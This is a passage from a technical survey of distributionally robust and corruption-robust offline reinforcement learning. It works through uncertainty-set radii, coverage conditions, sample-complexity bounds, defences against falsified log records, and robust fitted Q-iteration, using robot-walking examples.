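If the radius is too large, the policy loses reward under nominal conditions without gaining any under the expected disturbance. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025), which studies one-step decisions, identifies overly conservative policies as the main drawback of sets that contain every distribution within a given distance. An adversary that is too strong can also prevent learning. Tessler and colleagues found that their probabilistic method did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole. They suggest that α, which they had tuned on the hopping robot, may have been too large for this task.

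Because the effect accumulates over time, a radius that looks moderate for one transition can be extreme for a task of several hundred steps. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright and never falls under the nominal model. With γ = 0.99, its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Under a total variation set with radius 0.2 and a fail state, the opponent can make it fall with probability 0.2 at each step, and the value drops to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.8), or about 4.8. A policy trained against this set gains little from planning more than a few steps ahead. At a radius of 0.01, the value is about 50.

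Engineers can use the estimated values to detect a radius that is too large before they test the policy. If the worst-case values of most actions are close to the lowest possible return, or differ by less than the estimation error, the learner has little basis for choosing among them. With a KL set, another sign is that increasing the radius no longer changes the worst case, because it has already reached the lowest value among the nominal outcomes. These checks narrow the range of plausible radii, and engineers can then use test results to choose a radius within that range.

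## Checking whether the dataset covers enough

After choosing an uncertainty set, the engineers need enough records to estimate how a policy performs under the worst model in that set. Ordinary offline training needs good value estimates in the states that a good policy visits on the recorded robot. Robust training also needs them in states that the recorded robot rarely reached, because changed dynamics can take the same policy there.

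Suppose the robot has to walk along a plank, and the logs contain 1,000 runs. The robot starts every run by walking slowly, which is the best first command under every model in the set. It then ends up in the middle of the plank with probability 0.998 and at the edge with probability 0.002. At the edge, leaning inward keeps it on the plank and straightening up makes it fall. The policy that produced the logs chose between these two commands at random. On average, two runs reach the edge, and about 37 percent of such datasets contain no run in which the robot leans inward there.

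Suppose staying on the plank is worth 10 and a fall is worth 0. The nominal robot reaches the edge with probability 0.002, so a policy that straightens up there loses only 0.002 × 10 = 0.02. An ordinary learner can therefore choose the wrong action at the edge and still be nearly optimal. But a total variation ball of radius 0.2 contains a model that raises the probability of reaching the edge to 0.202 and changes nothing else. Under that model, the same policy loses 0.202 × 10 = 2.02.

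### Three coverage conditions

Coverage conditions compare how often a policy visits a state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the logs. Let d(s, a) be the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and let d_b(s, a) be the probability of that pair at that step in the logs. Each condition bounds the ratio d/d_b, but for different policies and transition models.

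Full concentrability limits the ratio for every policy the learner might consider. It holds if every pair has probability at least μ_min > 0 in the logs, since the ratio then cannot exceed 1/μ_min. The plank logs fail this condition because they contain no fast walking. Blanchet and colleagues list several earlier robust methods that need this kind of coverage, including robust fitted Q-iteration.

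Single-policy coverage limits the ratio only for the best policy under the nominal model. This is enough for ordinary offline methods that are conservative about poorly covered pairs. The plank logs satisfy this condition easily. At the edge, the best policy always leans and the recorded policy leaned half the time, so the ratio for leaning there is 2. The ratio is 1 for the other pairs the best policy visits.

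Robust partial coverage, which Blanchet and colleagues introduced, concerns the policy π* with the best worst-case return and counts its visits under every model in the uncertainty set. Its coefficient is

C = max over steps and over P in 𝒫 of Σ d_P(s, a)² / d_b(s, a)

where the sum runs over state-action pairs and d_P(s, a) is the probability that π* visits the pair under model P. The coefficient is 1 if π* visits every pair exactly as often as the logs do under all models, and larger otherwise. For the plank, the second step determines it:

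| Uncertainty set | Largest chance of reaching the edge | Coefficient C |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| KL ball, radius 0.161 | 0.064 | 5 |
| Total variation ball, radius 0.2 | 0.202 | 41 |

The number of runs needed for Blanchet and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to C, apart from logarithmic factors. By that measure, the total variation ball needs about 41 times as many runs as the nominal model alone. If the recorded robot could never reach the edge, C would be infinite for the total variation ball and 1 for the KL ball. The KL ball would need less data only because it contains no models in which the robot reaches the edge.

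With a total variation ball, partial coverage still requires the logs to include every state, although they can omit actions that π* does not take. This is because the opponent can send the robot from any state to any other with probability ρ. In a problem with S states, at least one of the pairs that π* may need has probability 1/S or less in the logs, so C is at least ρ²S. For ρ = 0.2 and 500 states, this bound is 20, however the engineers collect the data. With continuous states, the opponent can concentrate probability ρ on an arbitrarily small region, so no dataset keeps C finite, and a guarantee that depends on C needs a narrower set than the full ball.

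### Sample sizes in small problems

The most precise guarantees concern tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions to list in a table. *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate any given policy's worst-case return, with a bound on the error, and builds a learning method on that estimate. The gap between the learned policy's worst-case return and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, so halving the gap takes four times as much data.

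Blanchet and colleagues describe this as the first sample-efficient algorithm for the tabular case and say it requires data with full coverage. Panaganti and colleagues instead classify it as a method that assumes a generative model, which is a simulator that supplies samples for any state and action. Under either description, the guarantee does not apply to the plank logs.

*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) weakens the requirement to a form of robust partial coverage, for KL sets. The method estimates the nominal probabilities from observed frequencies and applies the robust Bellman update around that estimate. It also subtracts a penalty, which is larger for state-action pairs with fewer records, so the result is a lower confidence bound on the robust value. The policy therefore avoids pairs with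 few records unless the alternatives look worse.

A learner that can still collect data instead adds a bonus to rarely visited state-action pairs. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so the learner tries the pairs it knows least about.

According to Blanchet and colleagues, Shi and Chi's bound has no factor that grows exponentially with task length. It does depend on 1/d_min and 1/P_min, where d_min is the smallest positive probability of any state-action pair in the logs and P_min is the smallest positive transition probability under the optimal robust policy.

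The dependence on P_min arises because a KL opponent magnifies rare outcomes. Suppose a command makes the robot fall once in a thousand times. A KL ball of radius 0.1 lets the opponent raise that chance to about 0.037. With 500 records of the command, there is a 61 percent chance that none shows a fall. The estimated worst case then contains no falls, so its fall probability is too low by about 0.037. A total variation opponent adds ρ to the chance of a fall whether or not the records contain one, provided the learner knows that falls are possible, so the same omission causes an error of only 0.001.

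### When robustness makes learning easier or harder

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the coverage problem to study how robustness itself affects the number of samples needed. They assume a simulator of the nominal model that supplies equally many samples for each state-action pair, estimate the nominal model from these samples, and run robust value iteration on the estimate. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the table gives the total number of samples sufficient to bring the worst-case return within ε of the best, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

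| Problem | Samples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) |
| Robust, total variation | SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²) |
| Robust, chi-square | SA (1 + ρ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) |

The robust problem with total variation is never harder than the ordinary one, and with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2 it needs only a twentieth as many samples. Shi and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound by constructing pairs of problems so similar that, with too few samples, any method has at least a one-in-eight chance of missing the target on one of them.

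The robust problem needs less data because its states differ less in value. The opponent can move the robot to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so being in a good state is less of an advantage. The values of the best and worst states differ by at most 1/(γ max{1 − γ, ρ}), which is about 5 in this example, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. An error in the estimated probabilities therefore causes a smaller error in the estimated values.

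But part of the saving depends on holding ε fixed in absolute terms. An error of 1 is one percent of a spread of 100 but a fifth of a spread of 5. For an error of one percent of the spread, ε must be about 20 times smaller in the robust problem. Because the sample size grows with 1/ε², this multiplies the robust problem's sample size by about 400. Even after the saving, it then needs about 20 times as many samples as the ordinary problem, assuming the values fill the permitted spread.

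With a chi-square ball, robust learning can require much more data than ordinary learning. Near ρ = 1, the upper and lower bounds match, and the data requirement is 1/(1 − γ) times the ordinary one, or 100 times when γ = 0.99. At radius 0.284, which covers the stiff knee, the lower bound is about ten times the ordinary requirement, up to constants. As with KL, the difficulty comes from rare outcomes. A ball of radius 1 lets the opponent raise an outcome's probability from 0.001 to 0.033.

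Shi and colleagues extend both results to logs with uniform coverage, where 1/μ_min in effect replaces SA. This factor is at least 1,000 if any pair makes up only one in a thousand records, however often the other pairs occur. The comparison with the ordinary problem carries over to logs that cover every pair. It does not mean that robustness requires no extra data with the plank logs, where the ordinary learner could ignore the edge. Later work treats other kinds of uncertainty set. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) gives bounds for linear models under minimal coverage assumptions, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers s-rectangular sets.

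### Double pessimism

Shi and Chi's penalty relies on counting visits to each pair, which is impossible when exact states do not recur. Blanchet and colleagues replace it with a second worst case, over models that fit the logs. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the nominal model by maximum likelihood. In a tabular problem, this gives the observed frequencies.
2. Form a confidence region of models close to the estimate. For each logged pair, sum the absolute differences between the two next-state distributions and square the sum. A model belongs to the region if the average of these squares over the logs is at most ξ, a threshold that shrinks roughly as 1/n with the number of runs n.
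3. Put an uncertainty set of radius ρ around every model in the region.
4. Score each policy by its lowest return under any model in any of these sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

In symbols, the method solves

max over π of min over P in the confidence region of min over P̃ in 𝒫(P) of V^π(P̃)

where 𝒫(P) is the uncertainty set around P and V^π(P̃) is the return of π under model P̃. The minimum over P guards against limited data, and the minimum over P̃ guards against changed dynamics.

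A simplified tabular version shows how the two combine. Suppose each state-action pair has its own total variation confidence ball of radius c(s, a) around the estimate. The models within ρ of some model in that ball form a ball of radius c(s, a) + ρ around the same estimate. With two possible next states and 95 percent confidence for one pair, a standard bound gives c = 0.43 after ten records and 0.043 after a thousand. If ρ = 0.2, the combined radius is 0.63 after ten records and 0.24 after a thousand, and it approaches 0.2 as the number of records grows.

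The guarantee needs good coverage only for π* because the method chooses policies by their worst-case score. If the confidence region contains the true nominal model, no policy's score exceeds its true worst-case return. The chosen policy scores at least as high as π*, so its true worst-case return is at least the score of π*. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the method underrates π*, however much it underrates other policies.

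Blanchet and colleagues bound the loss by √C times the sum, over the steps of the task, of the error that models in the region make when predicting worst-case next-state values on the logged pairs. For a tabular problem with H steps and a total variation set, the bound is of order H²√(C S² A/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of runs n required for a loss of ε grows as C H⁴ S² A/ε². For a full ball, C is at least ρ²S, so at a fixed radius the required number of runs grows at least cubically with the number of states.

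With a KL set, the loss has a further factor of exp(H/λ)/ρ, where λ is a constant from a regularity assumption. If H = 100 and λ = 10, the exponential alone is about 22,000, and the required number of runs grows with its square. Blanchet and colleagues remark that their tabular analysis could avoid the exponential, as Shi and Chi's does, but would then depend on 1/d_min and 1/P_min. Those terms also become a problem with infinitely many states, and Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether a bound can avoid both them and the exponential.

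The general version is hard to compute because its confidence region limits an average over all logged pairs. Suppose ξ = 0.04. The opponent can choose a model with a total variation error of 0.1 at every pair, or one with an error of 0.32 at a single pair that makes up a tenth of the records and no error elsewhere. Because an error at one pair reduces the error allowed at the others, the region is not rectangular, and ordinary dynamic programming cannot find the worst case one pair at a time. With neural networks, the learner would have to search all networks that fit the logs almost as well as the best one, and repeat the search for each candidate policy. The simplified tabular version avoids this by giving every pair its own ball, but it needs repeated visits to the same pairs.

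### Robust optimization against missing data alone

If the engineers expect no change in the robot, they can set ρ to zero and keep only the confidence region. Optimizing for the worst case is then a form of conservatism. *Achieving The Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity Of Offline Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach by constructing a set of statistically plausible transition models that contains the true one with high probability. It shows that the policy with the best worst-case performance over this set is nearly optimal in the ordinary problem. The approach also extends to linear function approximation, where the guarantees require the data to cover only a single policy.

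The earlier choice between a long stride and a short step shows how the worst case replaces a penalty. Suppose the logs contain ten strides, eight of them successful, and 1,000 steps, all successful. With the radii above, the worst-case value is 10 × (0.8 − 0.43) = 3.7 for the stride and 7 × (1 − 0.043) = 6.7 for the step, so the policy takes the step. With 1,000 strides and the same success rate, the stride's value rises to 7.6 and the policy takes it, which is the right choice on the nominal robot. The lunge never occurs in the logs, so its plausible set contains every next-state distribution. It therefore gets the worst possible value, and the policy avoids it.

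How conservative the policy becomes depends on the radius ρ. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers the risk that a policy's true return falls short of its estimated worst-case return. For a large number of observations T, this risk is about e^(−ρT). Among estimators with the same risk, the distributionally robust one gives the least conservative lower bound on the return. For a risk of 5 percent, ρ should be about 3/T, or 0.0003 with 10,000 observations.

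Radii chosen this way are much too small to protect against changed dynamics. Engineers who want both kinds of protection have to add one to the other, as double pessimism does.

### Checks on a dataset

The definitions above suggest some checks for engineers to run before trusting a robust policy. In a tabular problem, they can count the records of every state-action pair. With continuous states, they can measure the distance from each state and action of interest to the nearest records. Several records from one stumble are not independent evidence about what leads to a stumble, so engineers should also count the separate runs that reached the region, though neither count can detect false records.

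Next, they can consider the rarest outcomes of each pair. An outcome that never appears in n independent records could still have a probability as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For example, a command with 300 records and no falls could cause a fall about once in 100 uses. A KL or chi-square set excludes outcomes missing from the records. Engineers who know from the hardware that a fall is possible should therefore add it to the estimated model or use a total variation set.

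For a third check, the engineers fit a transition model to the logs, compute the worst-case transitions that the robust update selects, and simulate a candidate policy under them. They then roughly estimate C by comparing the policy's visit frequencies with those in the logs. On the plank, the simulated robot would reach the edge in about a fifth of the runs, while about two in a thousand logged runs include the edge. A large gap suggests that coverage is poor. A small gap is only weak evidence of good coverage, because the fitted model is least reliable where records are scarce and the candidate may differ from π*.

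| Condition or quantity | What it depends on | Can the data establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has probability at least μ_min, finite problem | Frequencies in the logs | Yes, up to sampling error |
| Full concentrability, continuous states | Visits of every policy | No |
| Single-policy coverage | Visits of the unknown best policy | No |
| Robust partial coverage | Visits of the unknown policy π* under models that produced no records | No |
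| Smallest transition probability P_min | Outcomes that may not have occurred yet | No, only the smallest observed frequency |

For the conditions marked "no", engineers have to rely on what they know about how the logs were collected. They have some reason to expect good coverage if the recorded policy often took random actions or if the runs started from many different postures.

If the engineers can still collect data with the nominal robot, they can improve coverage without building a stiff one. They need records of what happens at the edge, which they can get by placing the nominal robot there. If 200 of the 1,000 plank runs had started at the edge, with the same random choice between leaning and straightening up, C for the total variation ball would have been about 1.2 instead of 41.

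## Handling a dataset that is itself corrupted

A log can cover every state and action that a policy needs and still contain false records. A sensor glitch may record the wrong lean angle for a robot, a script may score a step twice, or someone may edit the files. A policy trained on such a log learns from false states, actions, rewards or next states, even if it later runs on a healthy robot with accurate sensors. This differs from a sensor fault at deployment, where the training data may be correct but the policy gets wrong readings when it runs.

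Engineers can find some of these errors before training. Within a run, the next state in one record should equal the state in the following record, so a mismatch means one of them is wrong. If the reward is a known formula, they can recompute it from the state and action. Neither check catches a sensor that misread the lean, because the log then has the same wrong value in both places.

### How one false record spreads

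Suppose the robot once tried to jump from a certain posture and fell, ending the run with a reward of 0, but the log records a reward of 10. Each round of fitted Q-iteration carries the error one step further back. With γ = 0.9 and no other rewards, the error ten steps before the jump is still about 3.5. It also affects the value estimates for every other run that passes through the posture, because all runs share one Q-function.

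A false reward of −10 would usually spread less, because the update uses the maximum value over actions, and the jump doesn't affect that maximum as long as another action from the same posture has a higher estimated value.

True records of the same jump reduce the error. With 99 of them, the average reward is too high by 0.1. But if an action returns the robot to the state it started from, the error recurs at every step, and the value is too high by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99.

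A false next state can do more damage than a false reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values of two states can differ by up to 100. Recording a fall as an upright posture can therefore raise a target by up to 99, while a false reward within the normal range changes it by at most 1. Conservatism protects little against either error, because a false record counts as evidence.

### Guarantees and the error that remains

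In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an adversary inspect all N records and replace any share ε of them with arbitrary ones. (This is a different group from the one behind the state-adversarial decision process.) They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. A table of S states and A actions is the special case d = SA.

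For a task of H steps, they prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of dHε, even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner decides how to collect the data. This is because the adversary can concentrate its changes on the rarest state-action pair. With 500 states and ten actions, some pair makes up at most one in 5,000 records, so an adversary that may change one record in 10,000 can falsify at least half of that pair's records.

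Their method replaces the least-squares step of value iteration with a regression that tolerates outliers. If the data cover every direction in feature space, its loss is at most of the order of

B/√N + (σ + H)H²ε/ξ

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and B collects terms that do not depend on N or ε. The number ξ measures coverage of the least covered direction and is at most 1/d. More data removes the first term but not the second. With ten features and 100 steps, and ignoring constants, the second term exceeds the largest possible return once ε passes one in 100,000.

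With weaker coverage, the remaining loss grows with √ε, and the method needs to know ε or an upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues show why with a two-action example. Suppose action 1 makes up one percent of the records, always with a reward of 1, while action 2 has an average reward of 0.5. Either the log is correct, or the true reward of action 1 is always 0 and an adversary changed every record of it. The data are the same in both cases, however many records there are. A learner that finds the best action on clean data must choose action 1, so it loses 0.5 if the adversary changed the records.

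*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of the errors, whereas the share ε counts a slightly wrong reward as much as an absurd one. Its corruption level ζ is the sum, over all records, of how much corruption changes the expected Bellman target (the reward plus the value of the next state). It covers false rewards and next states, but not false states or actions. For n runs of well-explored data, the loss due to corruption is at most of the order of ζ/(nC), where C measures how good the exploration is. In the linear case this bound becomes dζ/n, which matches a lower bound.

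If the number of false records stays fixed while the dataset grows, ζ/n goes to zero and more data removes the error. If a fixed share of records is false, ζ grows in proportion to n and the error remains.

Ye and colleagues' method gives less weight to records with few similar records around them, because a single false entry does the most harm there. The weights depend on one another, so the method recomputes them until none changes by more than a factor of two. The theory requires the corruption level ζ to be known, but Ye and colleagues tune the corresponding setting in their experiments.

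The practical version trains ten Q-networks and uses their disagreement to set the weights. Across three simulated robots and four kinds of corruption, it averaged a return of 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without weights. About two thirds of that difference comes from one robot, HalfCheetah, which has the highest returns.

### Robust Implicit Q-Learning

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted each of the four elements of a record in turn and compared existing offline methods. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) was more robust than the other value-based methods. It fits V(s) to the Q-values of logged actions with an asymmetric squared error that gives more weight to the better actions, which avoids taking a maximum over actions missing from the log. The policy then imitates the logged actions, weighting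 each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

The imitation step appears to explain most of this resilience. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with direct maximization of the learned Q-function, performance fell almost to zero. They also bound the loss due to corruption by 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(Mζ/N), where R is the largest absolute reward, M measures coverage and ζ is a corruption level defined somewhat differently from that of Ye and colleagues. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if Mζ/N is below 0.0001, so it provides little guarantee for logs in which a third of the records are false.

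IQL still did badly with false next states. Robust IQL adds three components.

The method normalizes observations by subtracting the mean from each state coordinate and dividing by the standard deviation, using all states and next states in the log. This keeps coordinates with large numerical scales from dominating the fit. Earlier work had found little benefit from normalization on clean data, but here it helped with all four kinds of corruption.

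**Huber loss.** False next states produce a few extreme targets, which have a large influence under squared error. The Huber loss of an error x is x²/(2δ) up to |x| = δ and |x| − δ/2 beyond it, so an extreme target influences the estimate no more than a moderately wrong one. Suppose nine records of a command have a target of 100 and one has a target of 0. Least squares gives an estimate of 90, while the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives about 99.9.

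The Huber loss's estimate of 99.9 is better if the tenth record is false, but if the record is a real fall, the correct value is 90 and the loss has hidden a one-in-ten risk of falling. Yang and colleagues prove convergence to the correct average when the noise has mean zero and δ suits the noise, but corruption that pushes targets in one direction violates the zero-mean condition. Robust training against changed dynamics relies on rare bad outcomes, so engineers who combine it with a Huber loss should check that the loss has not discarded real falls.

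**Quantiles of several Q-functions.** IQL normally trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller value. Q-functions disagree more about corrupted records, so taking the minimum lowers those records' values and their weight in imitation. But when next states are false, repeating this can drive the estimates toward very large negative numbers. Robust IQL instead trains K Q-functions and takes a low quantile α. If five Q-functions give 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the minimum is 2, the 0.1 quantile is 3.6 and the 0.25 quantile is 6. With β = 3, the value used in the experiments, lowering a record's advantage Q − V by 1 cuts its imitation weight by a factor of about 20.

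The main experiments used logs of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper) from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. Each attack changed one element in 30 percent of the records. Random attacks added noise of up to one standard deviation to states, actions or next states, or replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. Adversarial attacks made the changes that most reduced the output of a pretrained value function, or reversed the sign of the reward. The experiments tested all trained policies in a clean environment.

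Robust IQL raised IQL's average score from 43.6 to 60.0 under random corruption and from 33.1 to 56.2 under adversarial corruption, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The largest gains came with corrupted next states. On Hopper, for example, the score under random corruption rose from 1.3 to 51.5. On maze tasks with 20 percent corruption, the average rose from 19.4 to 34.5. Training took only slightly longer, at 9.2 seconds per epoch compared with 8.7 for IQL.

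These scores are probably higher than engineers would get in practice, because Yang and colleagues chose K, α and δ separately for each task and attack. Engineers with a corrupted dataset may not know which element was corrupted, and they cannot compare settings on the real robot during offline training.

### Sequence models

A Decision Transformer learns to predict the logged action from recent states and actions and from the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the trajectory. A false reward changes the return-to-go at every earlier step of its trajectory, but the error does not spread to other trajectories through value updates, because the model does not use them.

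In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) add three defenses to the Decision Transformer and call the result the Robust Decision Transformer. The similarly named Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer is an unrelated method that defends against opponents.

- Embedding dropout randomly removes parts of the network's internal representation of each input during training, so that the policy depends less on any one false feature.
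- Gaussian weighting multiplies the loss for each action or reward by exp(−βe²), where e is the prediction error. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 keeps 78 percent of the weight and an error of 2 keeps about 2 percent.
- Iterative correction replaces logged actions and rewards with the model's own predictions when the prediction error is far above average. It leaves states unchanged.

Weighting and correction both treat records the model predicts badly as corrupted. The model can also predict a rare but correct action badly, so both methods, like the Huber loss, can treat that action as corrupted too.

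The experiments used small logs: a tenth of the runs for the three robots above, one percent for a robotic hand, and all of the already small datasets for a robot arm in a kitchen. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a row because the tasks differ between the large and small logs.

| Logs and corruption | Behavior cloning (plain imitation) | IQL | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
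|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, random (Yang and colleagues) | 23.7 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 46.0 | Not tested |
| Large, adversarial (Yang and colleagues) | 20.5 | 33.1 | 56.2 | 42.7 | Not tested |
| Small, random (Xu and colleagues) | 31.1 | Not tested | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 |
| Small, adversarial (Xu and colleagues) | 25.5 | Not tested | 30.1 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

Robust IQL beats the ordinary Decision Transformer on large datasets but loses to it on small ones. The difference in tasks does not explain this, because Robust IQL also loses on the three robots alone. There, with a tenth of the recorded runs and random corruption, it averages 13.7, compared with 21.2 for the Decision Transformer and 28.0 for its robust version. Even 28.0 is low, so a good defense against corruption does not make up for the missing data.

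### Later methods

Newer work mostly changes the optimizer or cleans the data. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) trains IQL and Robust IQL to find network weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and reports consistent gains for both. *ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise, to tell corrupted samples from clean ones and restore the dataset before training. In most of its tests, ordinary methods trained on the restored data beat their robust variants. If that result holds up, engineers could clean the log once and then use any training method.

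An earlier method, TRACER, instead models uncertainty about the values. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) reports an average gain of 22.4 percent when random corruption affects several elements at once. With one corrupted element, TRACER performed best in only 7 of 12 settings. These papers report gains over different baselines, which do not establish which method is best.

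*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) changes the rule for collecting data so that random actions replace 20 to 40 percent of the original ones. Its method performed best at every corruption level on a cube-moving task. In a maze, it performed best only at 40 percent, while an earlier method, ReBRAC, did better at milder corruption. If the robot carries out the random actions, the records are accurate and merely show poor behavior, so the results may not carry over to false records.

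### Corrupted logs and perturbed deployment together

A distributionally robust method can treat false next states as a further change in dynamics. If a fraction e of the next states recorded for a state-action pair is false, engineers can increase the total variation radius from ρ to ρ + e, as they would for wrongly executed actions. But e can be 0.5 for a rare pair even if only one in 10,000 records in the dataset is false, and a larger radius doesn't protect against false rewards.

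Xu and colleagues trained policies on logs with random errors in states, actions and rewards, then perturbed the observations the policies received. One test added random noise. The other sampled several perturbations and used the one that most changed the policy's action. The Robust Decision Transformer remained stable up to the largest perturbation scale, 0.5, while Robust IQL and the ordinary Decision Transformer lost much of their performance as the perturbations grew. RORL, an offline method designed for perturbed observations at deployment, failed because of the corrupted logs.

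Robust IQL and RORL thus each failed on the problem it was not designed for. Embedding dropout trains the policy to act on incomplete information, which may explain why the Robust Decision Transformer did better, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of dropout. The test also left the robot's dynamics unchanged, so it does not show how any of these policies would perform with stiff joints.

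## Training against changed dynamics with robust fitted Q-iteration

Panaganti and colleagues' robust fitted Q-iteration changes the regression target of ordinary fitted Q-iteration so that its average equals the worst case over a total variation ball around the nominal dynamics. It still uses only data logged under the nominal dynamics, but it fits a second function in every round, and its guarantee requires two assumptions that ordinary fitted Q-iteration does not need.

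### Rewriting the worst case as a nominal average

The difficult part of the robust Bellman operator is computing the lowest expected next-state value under any distribution within ρ of the nominal one. Here V(s′) denotes max_b Q(s′, b), and V_min denotes the lowest value of any state.

Choose a number η no smaller than V_min and cap the next-state values at η, so that a state worth more than η counts as η. Capping never raises a value, so the expected value under the opponent's distribution is at least the expected capped value. The capped values all lie between V_min and η, so moving probability ρ lowers their average by at most ρ(η − V_min). This gives a lower bound on the worst case for every η, and the best choice of η makes the bound exact:

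min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = max over η of { η − E[(η − V(s′))₊] − ρ(η − V_min)₊ }

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the expectation is under the nominal model. In optimization theory, the right-hand side is called the dual of the left. It replaces a search over distributions, which the engineers cannot sample from, with a search over one number. This search uses an average that they can estimate from the logs without importance weights.

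In the earlier example, a command left the robot upright, stumbling or fallen with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and these states had values of 10, 6 and 0. With ρ = 0.2 and η = 10, the expected shortfall below η is 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.8, and the last term is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The result is 10 − 1.8 − 2 = 6.2, which matches the worst case found earlier by moving probability directly. Other values of η give lower results, such as 4.2 at η = 6 and 5.8 at η = 12.

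The bound is highest at η = 10. As η increases, the bound changes at a rate of 1 − ρ, which is 0.8 here, minus the probability that the next state is worth less than η. That probability is 0.3 when η is between 6 and 10, so the bound rises, and 1 when η is above 10, so the bound falls. In general, the best η is the (1 − ρ) quantile of the next-state value.

Panaganti and colleagues derive the formula from a general result on divergences, which lets the opponent only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already allows. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves the same formula for a total variation ball that also contains new outcomes. This difference matters for the robot that never fell in the logs and whose next state was worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. With V_min = 0 and η = 10, the formula gives 10 − 0.8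 − 2 = 7.2, which includes the risk of a fall even though the logs contain none.

### The fail state

The formula still contains V_min, the minimum value over all states. The learner can look this up in a small table, but with a neural network and continuous joint angles, it would have to search the whole state space, and the search would tend to find states whose values the network underestimates.

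Panaganti and colleagues remove the search by assuming a fail state, which gives zero reward and which the robot never leaves under any model in the set. Their example is a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. If rewards are never negative, no state is worth less than the fail state, so V_min = 0 and the worst case becomes

max over η ≥ 0 of { (1 − ρ)η − E[(η − V(s′))₊] }

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* shows that, without this assumption or a similar one, robust learning with a total variation set is intractable in general for a learner that collects its own data. The paper relies on a weaker condition, that the lowest robust value is zero, and applies it to inventory control, where an absorbing emergency state corresponds to the fallen robot.

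A fail state also reduces the data coverage the method needs. The worst-case model shifts probability from the most valuable outcomes to the fail state, whose value is already known. Under this model, the robot therefore visits every other state no more often than it does under the nominal model, and records from the nominal robot cover those visits.

The same property limits what the policy learns. In the earlier plank example, the recorded robot reached the edge with probability 0.002 and had to lean inward there to avoid a fall. A total variation ball contains a model that often sends the robot to the edge, but a model that makes it fall immediately gives a lower return. Under the worst model, the robot reaches the edge with probability at most 0.002, so choosing the wrong action there lowers the worst-case return by at most 0.02. A policy can therefore be almost optimal by the robust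 criterion without learning to recover at the edge.

### One function in place of many optimizations

The best η differs from one state-action pair to the next, and a large problem has too many pairs to optimize each one separately. Panaganti and colleagues replace all the separate numbers by one function g(s, a). Given the current Q-function f, they fit g by minimizing its average loss over the N records:

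(1/N) Σ [ (g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − max_b f(s′ᵢ, b))₊ − (1 − ρ) g(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

If g can be any function, its value at one state-action pair does not restrict its value at another, so minimizing the average loss is the same as minimizing the loss at every pair the data distribution covers. A theorem from variational analysis makes this exact. Up to a term that does not depend on g, the loss is the standard one for quantile regression, so g(s, a) estimates the (1 − ρ) quantile of the next-state value, just as least squares estimates the mean.

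The worst case is the maximum of the dual over η, so any η other than the maximizer gives a smaller value. An error in g at some state-action pair therefore makes the estimated worst case there too low, as long as g does not depend on which next state the data happened to record.

That condition fails if g is flexible enough to memorize the records. With continuous states, each pair usually occurs once, so g can equal the observed next-state value in every record. In the example with values of 10, 6 and 0, the method would average 0.8 × 10, 0.8 × 6 and 0, which gives 6.56 instead of 6.2. g can match the true quantile only if it is smooth enough to pool records of similar states and commands.

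### The regression target and the full loop

With g in hand, the target for record i is

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ [ (1 − ρ) g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − (g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − max_b f(s′ᵢ, b))₊ ]
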